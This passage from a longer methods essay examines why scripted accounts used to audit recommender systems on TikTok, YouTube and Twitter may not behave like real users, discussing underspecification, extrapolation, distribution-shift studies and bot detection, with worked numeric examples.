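Training can easily return something like model B. The expression max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts each number in the network according to how a small change in it would affect the error on the training examples. For every example with x up to 0.8, the extra term is zero whatever number multiplies it, so changing the 5 would not affect the error. The 5 therefore stays close to its starting value, which is normally random. Another training run could leave −5 in the same place, and the script's score would then be 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. Real networks have many overlapping units, and engineers often add a penalty that shrinks unused weights, so the effect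 would rarely be this stark.

D'Amour and colleagues' first example is a simulated epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads from person to person and D is how many days people stay infectious. An epidemic with β = 1.1 and D = 1 and one with β = 0.15 and D = 20 both grow at 0.1 per day, so you can't tell them apart from early case counts. Calculating their peaks with the standard model gives about 0.4% of the population infected in the first case and 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found forecasts that fitted the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting value they gave the fitting procedure.

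They found the same problem with real data. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data, using different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The models did about equally well on people from the mainly British population they were trained on. Results varied far more on other participants, and a model's performance on the British test data barely predicted its performance elsewhere (the rank correlation was 0.135). They also retrained deep networks many times, changing only small details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Fifty copies of one image classifier were all about 75.9% accurate on ordinary test images, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. Across image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, they report that retrained models with near-identical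 test results performed differently on specially designed tests. None of these applications is a recommender system, but the problem arises because engineers select models by their average performance on familiar data, and they select recommenders the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues trace underspecification to a lack of positivity, also called the overlap condition. Overlap failed for the auditor because some users had histories that no script had, and it fails in the other direction for the engineer because no user had the script's history.

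Underspecification differs from structural failures, in which a misleading pattern really does improve performance on the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Retraining doesn't remove a flaw like that, because using the marks improves each new copy's performance on the training data too. A result from scripted accounts that persists through several updates is therefore more likely to come from the training data or the platform's design than from an accident of one training run. If the result disappears after an update, that doesn't necessarily mean the company changed a policy.

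Unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily produce a model's worst errors. In a theoretical example, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the inputs in a direction chosen to hurt one particular model. Its error roughly tripled, while models that differed only in their random features were hardly affected. Finding that direction required knowledge of the model. Auditors write their scripts without such knowledge, though a script may still hit a weak spot by chance.

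A platform can train several copies of its recommender and compare their scores for the scripted history. If the copies give similar scores for real users' histories but different scores for the scripted one, the scripted account's feed depends partly on chance differences between the copies. An outside auditor cannot make this comparison because they have access only to the deployed copy.

### Straight lines and averages

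Networks often follow regular patterns outside their training data. A ReLU network consists of a finite number of linear pieces, so its output eventually follows a straight line as the input moves in any direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that in two-layer ReLU networks this happens quickly once the input moves along a line from the origin beyond the range of the training data.

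A straight line is easy to predict only for someone who knows its slope. Above 0.8, models A and B are both straight, with slopes of 1 and 6. The paper also concludes that these networks can extrapolate correctly only if the true relationship is nearly linear, and people's appetite for a topic presumably isn't. Suppose that the raw score for another sad clip rises by 0.02 with each one watched that day, that no user in the training data watched more than 50, and that the ranker converts the raw score z into a probability of finishing the clip:

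probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

After 50 clips, z is 1 and the probability is 73%. A script left running overnight might reach 500 clips, where z is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, although a person who had watched that many would probably be tired of them. The ranker would put sad clips ahead of almost anything else, and the script's feed would be more extreme than any user's. With a negative slope, the sad clips would disappear instead. Engineers can prevent both outcomes by capping such counts or using their logarithms, which brings the input for 500 clips much closer to the input for 50.

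Kang and colleagues found a different pattern, in which a model's predictions tended to move closer to one constant value as its inputs became less familiar. This value was roughly the best guess the model could make without using the input. For a model that predicts whether users finish a video, it would be the share of all videos that users finish. The researchers trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as sketches for a model trained mostly on photographs. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data, which scores 0.5 if it can't tell the two apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

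Kang and colleagues trace this to the network's later layers, where the weights respond to patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from constants built into the network, which add up to something close to the best constant guess.

Outputs can grow along a line in one paper and drift towards an average in the other because the two papers cover different kinds of unfamiliar input. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, the inputs get larger and larger. Kang and colleagues limit the size of inputs in their theory, and in their experiments they mainly change the kind of image or text. A script can be unfamiliar in both ways. For example, it might play five hundred sad clips in a day, which is an unusually large number, or mix full views with one-second swipes, which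 is an odd pattern of ordinary numbers.

If predictions for a scripted account drift towards an average, the account gets a less personalised feed than a person with the same tastes. Suppose users finish 40% of all videos, and the ranker would give a human fan of sad clips a 90% chance of finishing a sad clip and a 30% chance of finishing a dance clip. If the predictions for a script move halfway to the average, they become 65% and 35%. The sad clip still ranks first, but its lead has halved, so rules that add variety to the feed can more easily push it down. The audit would then understate how strongly the platform responds to such a fan.

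A ranker's input also includes the candidate video, which remains familiar even when the history is not. Its predictions might therefore drift towards each video's own average instead of one overall figure, and the scripted account would be shown generally popular videos, much as a new account is. Kang and colleagues didn't test this, since none of their datasets concerns recommendation. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a model, and say they can't yet specify when and how far the pattern holds.

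The feed of kentucky_96 doesn't look like drift towards an average, since it reached 93% sad videos. The account's history may have been familiar enough, the ranker may have extrapolated upwards, or the candidate generator may have returned few other videos for the ranker to show. The recorded feed is consistent with all three explanations.

Engineers can also choose what a model falls back on when inputs are unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A blind guess loses points on average, so the best constant choice is to decline, and a model that drifts towards that choice on unfamiliar inputs declines more often. A platform could similarly make vetted, popular videos its recommender's fallback, and an audit with sufficiently odd scripts would then mostly test that fallback.

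### Experiments on recommenders

In a separate line of work, researchers train recommenders on one set of records and test them on records that differ in a known way. They mostly study three kinds of change. In a popularity shift, the mix of popular and obscure items changes. In a temporal shift, the test records come from a later period. In an exposure shift, the items users could react to differ from those the model must rank. In *Causal-Invariant Cross-Domain Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also consider differences between regions, as when a book recommender is trained on data from readers in Hong Kong and then used for readers in Beijing.

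In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) build tests for three kinds of distribution shift. For a popularity shift, they set aside 20% of the records, chosen so that popular and obscure items are evenly represented. For a temporal shift, they set aside each user's latest 20%. An exposure test ideally needs users' reactions to every item, which few datasets have, so they fill in the missing ratings by matrix factorisation. They split the remaining records into training data, validation data and an ordinary test set with the same distribution as the training data.

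The table compares ordinary and shifted tests. The LightGCN results come from *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). LightGCN is a common baseline that computes embeddings from the network of users and items. Its results measure recall at 20, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. The other results come from the 2026 paper and measure the hit rate at 10, how often a held-out item appears in the top ten. SASRec is a sequential model, and BIGRec is a language model adapted to recommendation.

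| Model and dataset | Shift | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, Yelp2018 (businesses) | Popularity | 9.10% | 0.35% | −96% |
| LightGCN, Food (recipes) | Time | 5.17% | 4.04% | −22% |
| LightGCN, KuaiRec (short videos) | Exposure | 2.72% | 11.20% | +312% |
| BIGRec, MovieLens-10M (films) | Time | 0.66% | 0.53% | −20% |
| SASRec, MovieLens-10M (films) | Time | 0.47% | 0.50% | +6% |
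| BIGRec, Book-Crossing (books) | Exposure | 1.64% | 0.53% | −68% |
| SASRec, Book-Crossing (books) | Exposure | 1.70% | 0.33% | −81% |

The percentages are low because the models choose from thousands of items. Ten random picks from the 10,681 films in MovieLens-10M would include a given film 0.09% of the time.

The relative changes don't reflect the shift alone. Accuracy on KuaiRec appears to quadruple, but unfamiliar data are very unlikely to improve a recommender. The shifted test set contains different records, so the right items may be easier to predict. The same caution applies to the drops in accuracy, especially on Book-Crossing, where some of the "right" answers are a model's estimates.

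The popularity result is too large to explain away like this, though its exact size is uncertain. *Causal Negative Sampling via Diffusion Model for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists a baseline whose KuaiRec results match LightGCN's to the last digit, so it is presumably the same model. On the shifted Yelp2018 test, the baseline scores 0.79% instead of 0.35%, which would make the loss 91%. The graph paper's own method, designed to withstand such shifts, still falls from 12.05% to 1.68%.

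This matters most for scripts that pursue a niche interest. Recommenders often learn by contrasting items a user chose with items they didn't. According to the negative-sampling paper, someone may not have chosen an obscure band only because the service never suggested it. Training then treats the band as disliked and moves it away from the people who would enjoy it. A script that watches only forestry videos might therefore be recommended few of them, and an auditor could mistake this for a deliberate limit on the topic.

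The time shifts are the closest to everyday use, since every recommender predicts the future from the past. Under these shifts, accuracy falls by only about 20% in two cases and rises slightly in the third. But the 2026 experiments include only users with at least 20 recorded interactions, or at least 40 on Yelp2018, so they provide no evidence about new accounts.

All these experiments differ from a scripted audit in what they change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) state the usual assumption in *GenCAR*, which is that people's stable preferences and the way they choose items stay the same and only the environment changes. Their method improved recall at 10 over the model it builds on by 11.0% under a temporal shift, 19.1% under an exposure shift and 43.5% under a popularity shift. In a scripted audit, the environment is the same as for everyone else on the platform that day, but the behaviour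 is new. A recommender that copes well with a changed environment, such as a new season, might therefore still handle scripted behaviour badly.

These studies mostly measure accuracy, whereas audits measure the content of feeds. If the hit rate falls from 0.66% to 0.53%, the top ten less often include the film that the user went on to choose. The other films in the list may have become more violent, more political or more alike, or they may not have changed in these ways. Accuracy could also hold steady while the political share of a feed doubles. Researchers in this field can inspect their models but work with public datasets, while auditors study production systems whose models they can't inspect.

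Researchers could test a recommender for underspecification by training several copies of an open one on public records, each with a different random seed. They would then give each copy real users' histories and scripted histories on the same topics, and compare the content of the recommendations. If the copies recommended similar content for the real histories but different content for the scripted ones, that would be direct evidence of underspecification in that recommender, though not necessarily in TikTok's.

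### People who really do binge

An auditor can reply that some people watch one topic for hours, so a script that does the same is rare but still within the range of the data. On a platform with 100 million users, a habit shared by one person in 100,000 produces 1,000 histories. That may be enough for a large network to learn what such people do next. In the toy example, training on even a few users above 80% would tend to correct the 5.

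The reason is weak, however, because training minimises average error. Suppose model A is correct and one user in 100,000 has an entirely political history. Model B's squared error for that user is (2 − 1)² = 1, so its average error over all users is only 0.00001 higher than model A's. Engineers comparing overall test results would be unlikely to notice the difference. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained image classifiers and changed only the seed, accuracy varied by about a tenth of a percentage point.

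The script also has to resemble those 1,000 people in the other features the model uses. Suppose that one in 100 of them has never liked, searched or followed anything, which leaves ten. If one in 1,000 of those watches every clip either in full or for a single second, the expected number of matches is 0.01, so probably nobody on the platform behaves like the script. The closest matches in the training data might be other bots, if the platform hasn't removed them.

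The strength of the auditor's reply therefore depends on which features the model responds to. If the model responds mainly to topics, all 1,000 people are relevant, and the script is a reasonable stand-in for them. If it responds strongly to mechanical watch times or missing searches, the script has hardly any human counterparts. Viewing histories that nearly 900 Americans shared with the Washington Post give some support to the first possibility, because mental health videos were unusually persistent in their feeds too. The histories don't show that these feeds became as one-sided as kentucky_96's.

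An auditor can look for the problem without access to the model by running scripts that differ only in their share of political content. With shares of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, model A would give scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, while model B would give 0.7, 0.8, 1.4 and 2. The feeds would reflect these scores only indirectly, but a sudden jump in the feeds' political content above 80% would be a warning. It wouldn't prove that the model is extrapolating, because real users who binge on political content might experience the same jump. But the auditor would know not to apply the result for the 100% script to users with more mixed histories.

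## How scripted accounts differ from people and which differences matter

A script only needs to match people on the features that affect the feed. So an auditor has to know how much each of the script's settings differs from people's, and how strongly the outcome changes with that setting. Researchers have measured parts of both on TikTok, Twitter and YouTube.

### What a platform can observe

Users can request data files from TikTok that show much of what it stores about them. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) uses such files from 347 users, covering 9.2 million recommended videos. The files list each video, like, search, share and comment with its time, along with favourites, followed accounts, private messages and purchases. They also give the IP address, device, network and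 mobile carrier for each login. A scripted account that only watches videos leaves most of these fields empty.

The donors watched about 45% of videos to the end and skipped most of the others before the halfway point. Most donors finished between 30% and 50% of their videos. The share of videos they finished stayed stable over time, but the number they watched per day doubled after 80 days, and their likes on videos from followed accounts doubled after 120 days. The donors were also more likely to finish videos from accounts they didn't follow than from those they did, so a script that always finishes videos from followed accounts would reverse this pattern.

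*Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) reports how much people read on Twitter in one sitting, using data from a browser extension that volunteers installed. The table lists such figures beside common script settings.

| What the platform observes | People | Common script setting | Source of human figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Often years; habits change over months | Minutes to months | Zannettou and colleagues |
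| Length of history | About 26,500 TikTok videos per donor | Often between 5 and a few hundred videos | Zannettou and colleagues |
| Variety of history | Usually several interests | One topic | – |
| Watch time | About 45% of TikTok videos finished | A fixed share, or all of one topic and nothing else | Zannettou and colleagues |
| Choice among recommendations | Varies, and people ignore many | The top item, a fixed position or autoplay | – |
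| Session length | Median of 30 tweets; about a quarter of sessions reach 50 | The same number every time, such as 50 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Social ties | Three-quarters of Twitter users follow over 150 accounts, a third over 1,000 | None to about 60 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Device | Mostly a phone app | A desktop browser | – |
| Signs of automation | Real clicks, irregular hours | Loaded links, regular timing | – |

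Scripted accounts need to reproduce the variation in real users' behaviour as well as the averages. A hundred accounts that each finish 45% of videos match the donors' average but have none of their variety. Auditors can reproduce the variation in session length, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti publish the whole distribution and a script can draw a new length from it for each session.

The table doesn't show which differences matter. An earlier scripted audit of TikTok, cited by Zannettou and colleagues, found that language, location, likes, follows and watch time all affected the feed. It found that follows had the strongest influence, but the Journal's accounts may never have followed anyone.

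### Which settings changed YouTube's recommendations

Realistic accounts are expensive, so auditors want to know which shortcuts don't distort their results. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested this in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* by running groups of scripted accounts that differed in one setting.

Each account first watched 32 training videos. The niche training videos came from fringe Reddit forums, such as one for people who believe the earth is flat, and averaged 25,000 views. The mainstream training videos were popular videos on the same topics, found through searches such as "flat earth debunked", and averaged 5.9 million views. The account then opened a seed video on an unrelated topic, either a niche one with 7,100 views or a mainstream one with 3.8 million.

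The accounts started at the seed and followed recommendations for ten steps. YouTube offered at least 40 recommendations at each step, too many to explore fully, so the researchers sampled five paths. One always took the top recommendation, one always took the bottom one, and three took recommendations from positions in between. Each path needed its own account because watching videos on one path would have changed the recommendations on the next. The five paths make up a tree, and the researchers collected at least four trees for each setting.

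They synchronised the crawls so that the accounts being compared reached the same position in their trees within seconds of each other. All crawls ran from one location and used YouTube servers in the same region. New uploads and regional differences should therefore have affected both groups equally.

Chandio and colleagues compared the trees on three measures. One is the average number of views of the recommended videos. Another is channel diversity in bits, which for 40 recommendations is 0 if they all come from one channel and 5.3 if they come from 40 different ones. The last is how similar the videos' titles and descriptions are, as judged by a language model. The effect of a setting is then

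effect = difference between trees with different settings − difference between trees with the same setting

Subtracting the last term removes the drift between identical accounts. In the table, an asterisk marks an effect whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A negative effect on similarity means changing the setting made the trees' topics less alike.

| Settings compared | Average views (millions) | Effect on views (95% interval) | Effect on diversity | Effect on similarity |
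|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream or niche training, mainstream seed | 7.15 / 4.94 | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33)* | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Mainstream or niche training, niche seed | 4.32 / 1.80 | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19)* | −0.04 | −0.06* |
| Mainstream or niche seed, mainstream training | 10.71 / 7.78 | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31)* | 0.00 | −0.08* |
| Mainstream or niche seed, niche training | 4.93 / 1.72 | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05)* | 0.28* | −0.06* |
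| History cleared or kept | 12.34 / 8.47 | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46)* | 0.26 | −0.08* |
| Logged in or cookies only | 9.20 / 7.72 | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Watching 100% or 50% | 7.69 / 7.84 | −0.29 (−0.86 to 0.28) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | 12.13 / 9.55 | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | 14.11 / 13.59 | −0.85 (−2.10 to 0.43) | −0.22 | 0.01 |
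| Real clicks or loaded links | 7.62 / 6.93 | 0.02 (−0.59 to 0.64) | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Top or bottom recommendation | 8.33 / 7.47 | 0.16 (−0.65 to 0.98) | 0.08 | −0.06* |
| First or tenth step | 13.73 / 5.97 | 5.86 (5.04 to 6.67)* | 1.14* | −0.09* |

A single seed video affected views more than all 32 training videos did, both when the other setting was mainstream (1.51 against 0.84, with overlapping intervals) and when it was niche (2.87 against 1.82). Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias. It probably exaggerates the effect of one-topic scripts, because the latest video in a conspiracy script is always another conspiracy video. A person who watches one between a recipe and a football match soon gives YouTube a newer video on a different topic to base recommendations on.

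The first four rows also show that the same change of training set had about twice the effect on views after a niche seed as after a mainstream one. The effect therefore varied with the account's behaviour.

Depth had the largest effect on views. Recommendations at the tenth step had less than half as many views as those at the first, came from fewer channels and were more alike. An auditor who reports only the end of a long chain would make YouTube's recommendations seem more obscure than one who looks at the first page. Following the top rather than the bottom recommendation also changed the topics. The paper's text doesn't list this among its significant results, but the interval, −0.08 to −0.03, excludes zero.

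Synchronisation mattered. Accounts that watched half of each video received recommendations averaging 7.84 million views in one set of trees and 12.13 million in another. Whether timing or chance caused this gap, an auditor who compared these accounts in one set with accounts using a different setting in the other could have mistaken it for an effect of the setting, larger than the effect of any seed.

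Chandio and colleagues conclude from the other rows that auditors can save money by using browser cookies instead of accounts, watching only part of each video, and loading links instead of clicking them. They suggest that watch time made no difference because YouTube may count a view after 30 seconds or less, which is 10% of a five-minute video. Watching only part of each video would be risky on TikTok, because watch time is a central signal there and 10% of a 35-second clip is 3.5 seconds.

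Even on YouTube, the evidence that these settings don't matter is limited, because each comparison uses only about four trees per setting. For watching 50% or 25% of each video, the interval extends to 1.53 million views, so the data can't exclude an effect as large as the 1.51 million measured for one change of seed. The evidence for clicks is more reassuring, since the interval ends at 0.64 million. To claim that two settings are equivalent, an auditor should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and collect enough trees to exclude anything larger.

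The paper also discusses two earlier audits, one that found YouTube leaned left and one that found it leaned right. The audits differed in their seed videos, watch time and handling of account histories. Chandio and colleagues write that each of these can significantly influence recommendations, but their own experiments support this only for seed videos and clearing histories, not for watch time.

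Every row of the table compares scripts with other scripts. Similar recommendations for logged-in accounts and cookie-only browsers therefore don't show that either group gets the recommendations real users get. The logged-in accounts were new, had watched the same 32 videos as the others and came from Google's business service at $8 a month each. Comparing the two groups can't reveal the effect of a difference from real users that both share, such as the lack of a long history. If people with long histories were shown videos averaging 3 million views, for example, the two groups' averages could match each other and still be far from that figure. Chandio and colleagues recommend studying real users' browsing to learn how the algorithm affects people.

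### Friends, sessions and politics on a simulated Twitter

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used data from real users to build a simulated platform. Their browser extension, Horus, recorded what 739 Twitter users saw between October 2022 and January 2024. The data contain 16.7 million displays of tweets, 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. They trained models on these data to predict whether a given user would like or retweet a given tweet.

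They then picked 6,363 real accounts that were active in French political discussion and collected tweets from many of the accounts these users followed, which the paper calls their friends. For 15 days in March 2023, each simulated user logged in once a day at a random hour, chosen to match the volunteers' habits. The simulation gathered friends' tweets from the previous 18 hours and put them in two orders, newest first and by engagement score:

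score = P(like) + P(retweet)

The simulation drew the number of tweets each user read from the distribution of the volunteers' real sessions. Because it includes users with few friends and users with many, it shows what an auditor would find by creating only accounts with few friends.

An audit of accounts with 10 to 100 friends would find that the median tweet is 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one, a ratio of 1.7. With a realistic mix of users, the medians are 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, a ratio of 5.8. Somebody with a thousand friends always has tweets that are a few minutes old. A chronological feed puts these at the top, while the ranked feed picks from the full 18 hours of tweets. An audit of accounts with few friends would therefore miss much of ranking's effect on tweet age. An earlier scripted audit of Twitter gave each account 55 to 59 friends.

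Short sessions overstate how much ranking reduces the variety of authors in a feed, whereas accounts with few friends understate it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measure this variety by perplexity, the number of equally frequent authors that would give the same variety. Ranking reduced perplexity by 40.0% if users read only the top ten tweets, but by 29.8% with realistic session lengths. (They write in one sentence that having few friends leads to an overestimate, but their correlations and discussion indicate an underestimate.) An auditor who uses short sessions and accounts with few friends can't count on the two errors cancelling out.

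At least one unrealistic setting did less harm. Ranking made friends' shares of the feed more unequal than their shares of the posting, by 38.9% with realistic sessions and by 35.6% with sessions fixed at 50 tweets. The fixed length would have been an acceptable shortcut for this measure.

The political results depend on which users an auditor averages over. In Twitter's own experiment, which *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* reports, nearly two million accounts received a chronological feed for comparison. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti likewise measure amplification against a chronological feed:

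amplification = (times shown in ranked feed / times shown in chronological feed) − 1

Across all simulated users, ranking amplified tweets from far-right members of the French parliament by 69.6%, and right-wing politicians gained more than left-wing ones. When the researchers split the users by political leaning, ranking mostly favoured politicians close to each user's own views. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from the centrist governing party. Two audits could therefore reach opposite results if all the accounts in one leaned left and all the accounts in the other leaned right.

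Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that ranking "merely favors content aligned with users' ideological preferences". This is too strong, because the right still gained overall, even if that gain came from many users each seeing more of what they like. There was also an exception to the pattern. With ranking, far-left users saw up to 102.4% more tweets from some far-right politicians, who shared their hostility to elites, which a left–right scale doesn't capture.

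The choice of outcome can reverse a result. For the left-wing party LFI, ranking reduced the number of far-left users who saw at least one of its tweets by 9.7% but raised the number of times its tweets appeared in their feeds by 34.4%.

Unlike Twitter, the simulation leaves out posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, counts likes and retweets equally and treats each day's feed as independent, so it can't show how a script's behaviour affects its later recommendations. Amplification in the simulation ranged from 11.8% to 107.8%, whereas Twitter's researchers reported figures above 100% and as high as 153.1%. The direction of the errors caused by having few friends and short sessions is more reliable than their size, because it follows largely from how many tweets a ranking has to choose from.

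### Checking whether an input is familiar

The simulation is useful only if the engagement models work for the simulated users, who are not the people on whose data the researchers trained them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this with a method from *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020). Treat each training example as a point whose coordinates are its features, such as a tweet's age and its author's number of followers. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A new point x lies inside if it is a weighted average of training points:

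x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

Suppose a model has two features, the number of friends and the number of tweets read, and its training data contain only three people, at (10, 10), (1,000, 10) and (10, 100). The hull of these points is a triangle. Somebody with 900 friends who reads 90 tweets is within the range of each feature but outside the triangle, because nobody in the data both has many friends and reads many tweets. Checking each feature separately would not show that this person is outside the hull.

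Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared how well their models predicted engagement inside and outside the hull, and verified that the simulated feeds closely resembled the training data. Their article gives no figures for this check and refers readers to Bouchaud's *Skewed perspectives* (2024) for details.

A model can predict poorly even for a point inside the hull. In the example, (400, 40) lies inside the triangle but far from all three people. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* notes that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known examples, than in an empty region inside it.

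With many features, the check becomes uninformative for a different reason. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users whose features are independent of one another. A new user has a 99.8% chance of falling within the others' range on any single feature, but only a 13.5% chance of doing so on all of 1,000 features. The convex hull lies inside those ranges, so the new user is even less likely to fall within it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) concludes that new samples almost surely lie outside the hull in high dimensions, including in embeddings. If nearly every real user also fails the check, an auditor learns nothing when a script fails it.

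Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that activity in a trained network's last hidden layer varies in only a few dimensions, and that most test samples do lie inside the hull there. But he also finds that hull membership doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion. In any case, outside auditors can't observe a platform's hidden layers.

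A more practical check is to train a classifier to tell scripted histories from those donated by real users, much as Kang and colleagues did with images. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor can find out which features distinguish the scripts and correct them. The classifier may also pick up differences that the platform ignores, so its success is a reason to investigate those features rather than discard the audit.

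Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation also uses boosted trees rather than deep networks to model engagement. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which returns a fixed number for each combination of answers to questions such as whether a tweet is more than three hours old. If the highest threshold for an author's followers is one million, two million and ten million count the same. A ReLU network's scores may instead keep changing linearly as the number grows, until they are extreme. So although the simulation is good evidence that unrealistic settings change an audit's results, it can't show additional errors that a deep recommender might make on unfamiliar histories.

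### What accounts without a history can show

Some auditors use accounts with no history instead of imitating people's histories. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) audited the French news section of YouTube from 17 January to 10 April 2022, the day of the first round of the presidential election. They ran over 12,000 sessions, each in a new browser without cookies. Each session opened a random video from the section, played it for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more. At each step, the script recorded about 20 recommendations beside the video, 1.31 million in all.

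Figeac and colleagues labelled the 1,000 most frequent sources, which account for 89.6% of the recommendations. Between the first and fifth steps, combined recommendations of television, radio, press and online news outlets fell by 28.6%, from about 210,000 to 150,000, while recommendations of creators who work mainly on YouTube rose from 51,000 to 65,000. Among politicians, those from the far left and far right dominated at every step.

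The paper's figures for politicians are inconsistent. The text gives 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, while the regressions list about 88,000 and 15,000. The figure of 444,116 also exceeds the roughly 300,000 recommendations for all YouTube creators, a group that includes these politicians. In both sets of figures, the centre, moderate left and moderate right each have hundreds of recommendations, so only the size of the imbalance is in doubt.

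Watching a far-left video multiplied the odds of another far-left recommendation by about 7.5 (a log-odds coefficient of 2.01). For far-right videos, the odds increased by a factor of about 14 (a coefficient of 2.65). But Figeac and colleagues attribute the dominance of the extremes mainly to the starting distribution, because the extremes already dominated at the first step.

This supports a claim about what YouTube recommended to browsers that had no history and started in the French news section that spring. The claim is useful to a regulator because a company can't attribute the imbalance to a user's past viewing. It also requires no assumption about how people behave over months. But the first recommendations appeared beside a video the script had just opened, and Chandio and colleagues found that a single recent video can have a large effect. The baseline therefore depends on which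 videos the news section offered as starting points.

Figeac and colleagues point out that the audit can't show whether YouTube amplified the extremes or reflected what was available. If 95% of the available political videos came from the far left and far right, recommending them 95% of the time would show no preference for them. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling the result a structural bias of the recommender, unless "bias" only means uneven output. The audit also can't show what people with established histories saw, and its later steps describe viewers who let autoplay run, although real viewers often ignore recommendations.

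### If the platform suspects a bot

The French audit started new browsers on three machines 180 times a day, a pattern that a platform might notice. Figeac and colleagues report no check of whether YouTube treated these sessions differently. If YouTube served suspected bots a standard list, the audit may have measured the baseline for bots rather than for new visitors.

A platform that suspects an account is a bot could ignore its watch time, show it generic popular videos or leave it out of experiments with new rankings. This is harder for an auditor to notice than a ban. Suppose the platform recognises 40% of scripted accounts and gives them an unpersonalised feed. If a signal would raise the outcome by 10 percentage points for an ordinary user, the auditor would measure an average rise of only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A finding that a recommender has no rabbit holes is especially vulnerable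 to this error.

Unequal detection can create an effect out of nothing. Say that ordinary users get 30% political videos and suspected bots get 10%, whatever their stated age. If the platform recognises 60% of the "older" accounts but only 20% of the "younger" ones, perhaps because it got a batch of older accounts from one supplier, the averages are

older: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

younger: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

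The auditor would report an eight-point effect of age that doesn't exist. Assigning ages to accounts and machines at random prevents this, as long as age itself doesn't make the platform more likely to treat an account as suspicious.

Chandio and colleagues note that browsing without real clicks is a common sign of a bot and may lead servers to respond differently. They tested for this by comparing clicks with loaded links, and found no detectable difference. But software controlled the browser in both groups, so YouTube may have treated neither as a bot, or it may have recognised both by something they shared. Recommendations in the same study changed with the training videos and the seed, so YouTube was not sending every account one generic list. It could still have given the accounts' behaviour less weight than it gives a person's.

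Testing for that requires human volunteers. They could follow the script's rule by hand on ordinary phones, for example by finishing every clip tagged #depression and swiping past the rest, while software applies the same rule to otherwise similar accounts at the same time. If feeds differ more between the two groups than within each group, the platform is responding to something other than the choice of videos.

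The difference might come from the phone rather than the automation, so the auditor should test all four combinations of person or software with phone or desktop browser. People also can't swipe at exactly the same moment as a program, and these small timing differences may affect the feed even if the platform never suspects a bot. Varying the program's timing, network and clicks one at a time can help find the cause.

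The auditor should also record CAPTCHAs, warnings and bans, and check whether the feeds of banned accounts had become less personalised before the ban. Because platforms update their detection methods, the results of a check made before a six-month audit may no longer hold by the end. Only the company can directly confirm which accounts it flagged and how it treated them.

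## YouTube results from scripted accounts and from real users

Researchers have used both scripted accounts and records of what real people watched to study whether YouTube's recommender leads people to more extreme content, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared.

*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covered 23 YouTube studies dated 2013 to 2021. Fourteen implicated the recommender in leading viewers to problematic videos, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. But only four of the 23 gave their accounts search and watch histories, so most of this evidence is about recommendations that were hardly personalised. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019 to show fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, so the older findings may no longer hold.

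A claim that a feed becomes "more extreme" also needs a baseline. A feed can be more extreme at the twentieth video than at the first, but still milder than what the viewer would have looked up without recommendations.

### Accounts trained on political videos

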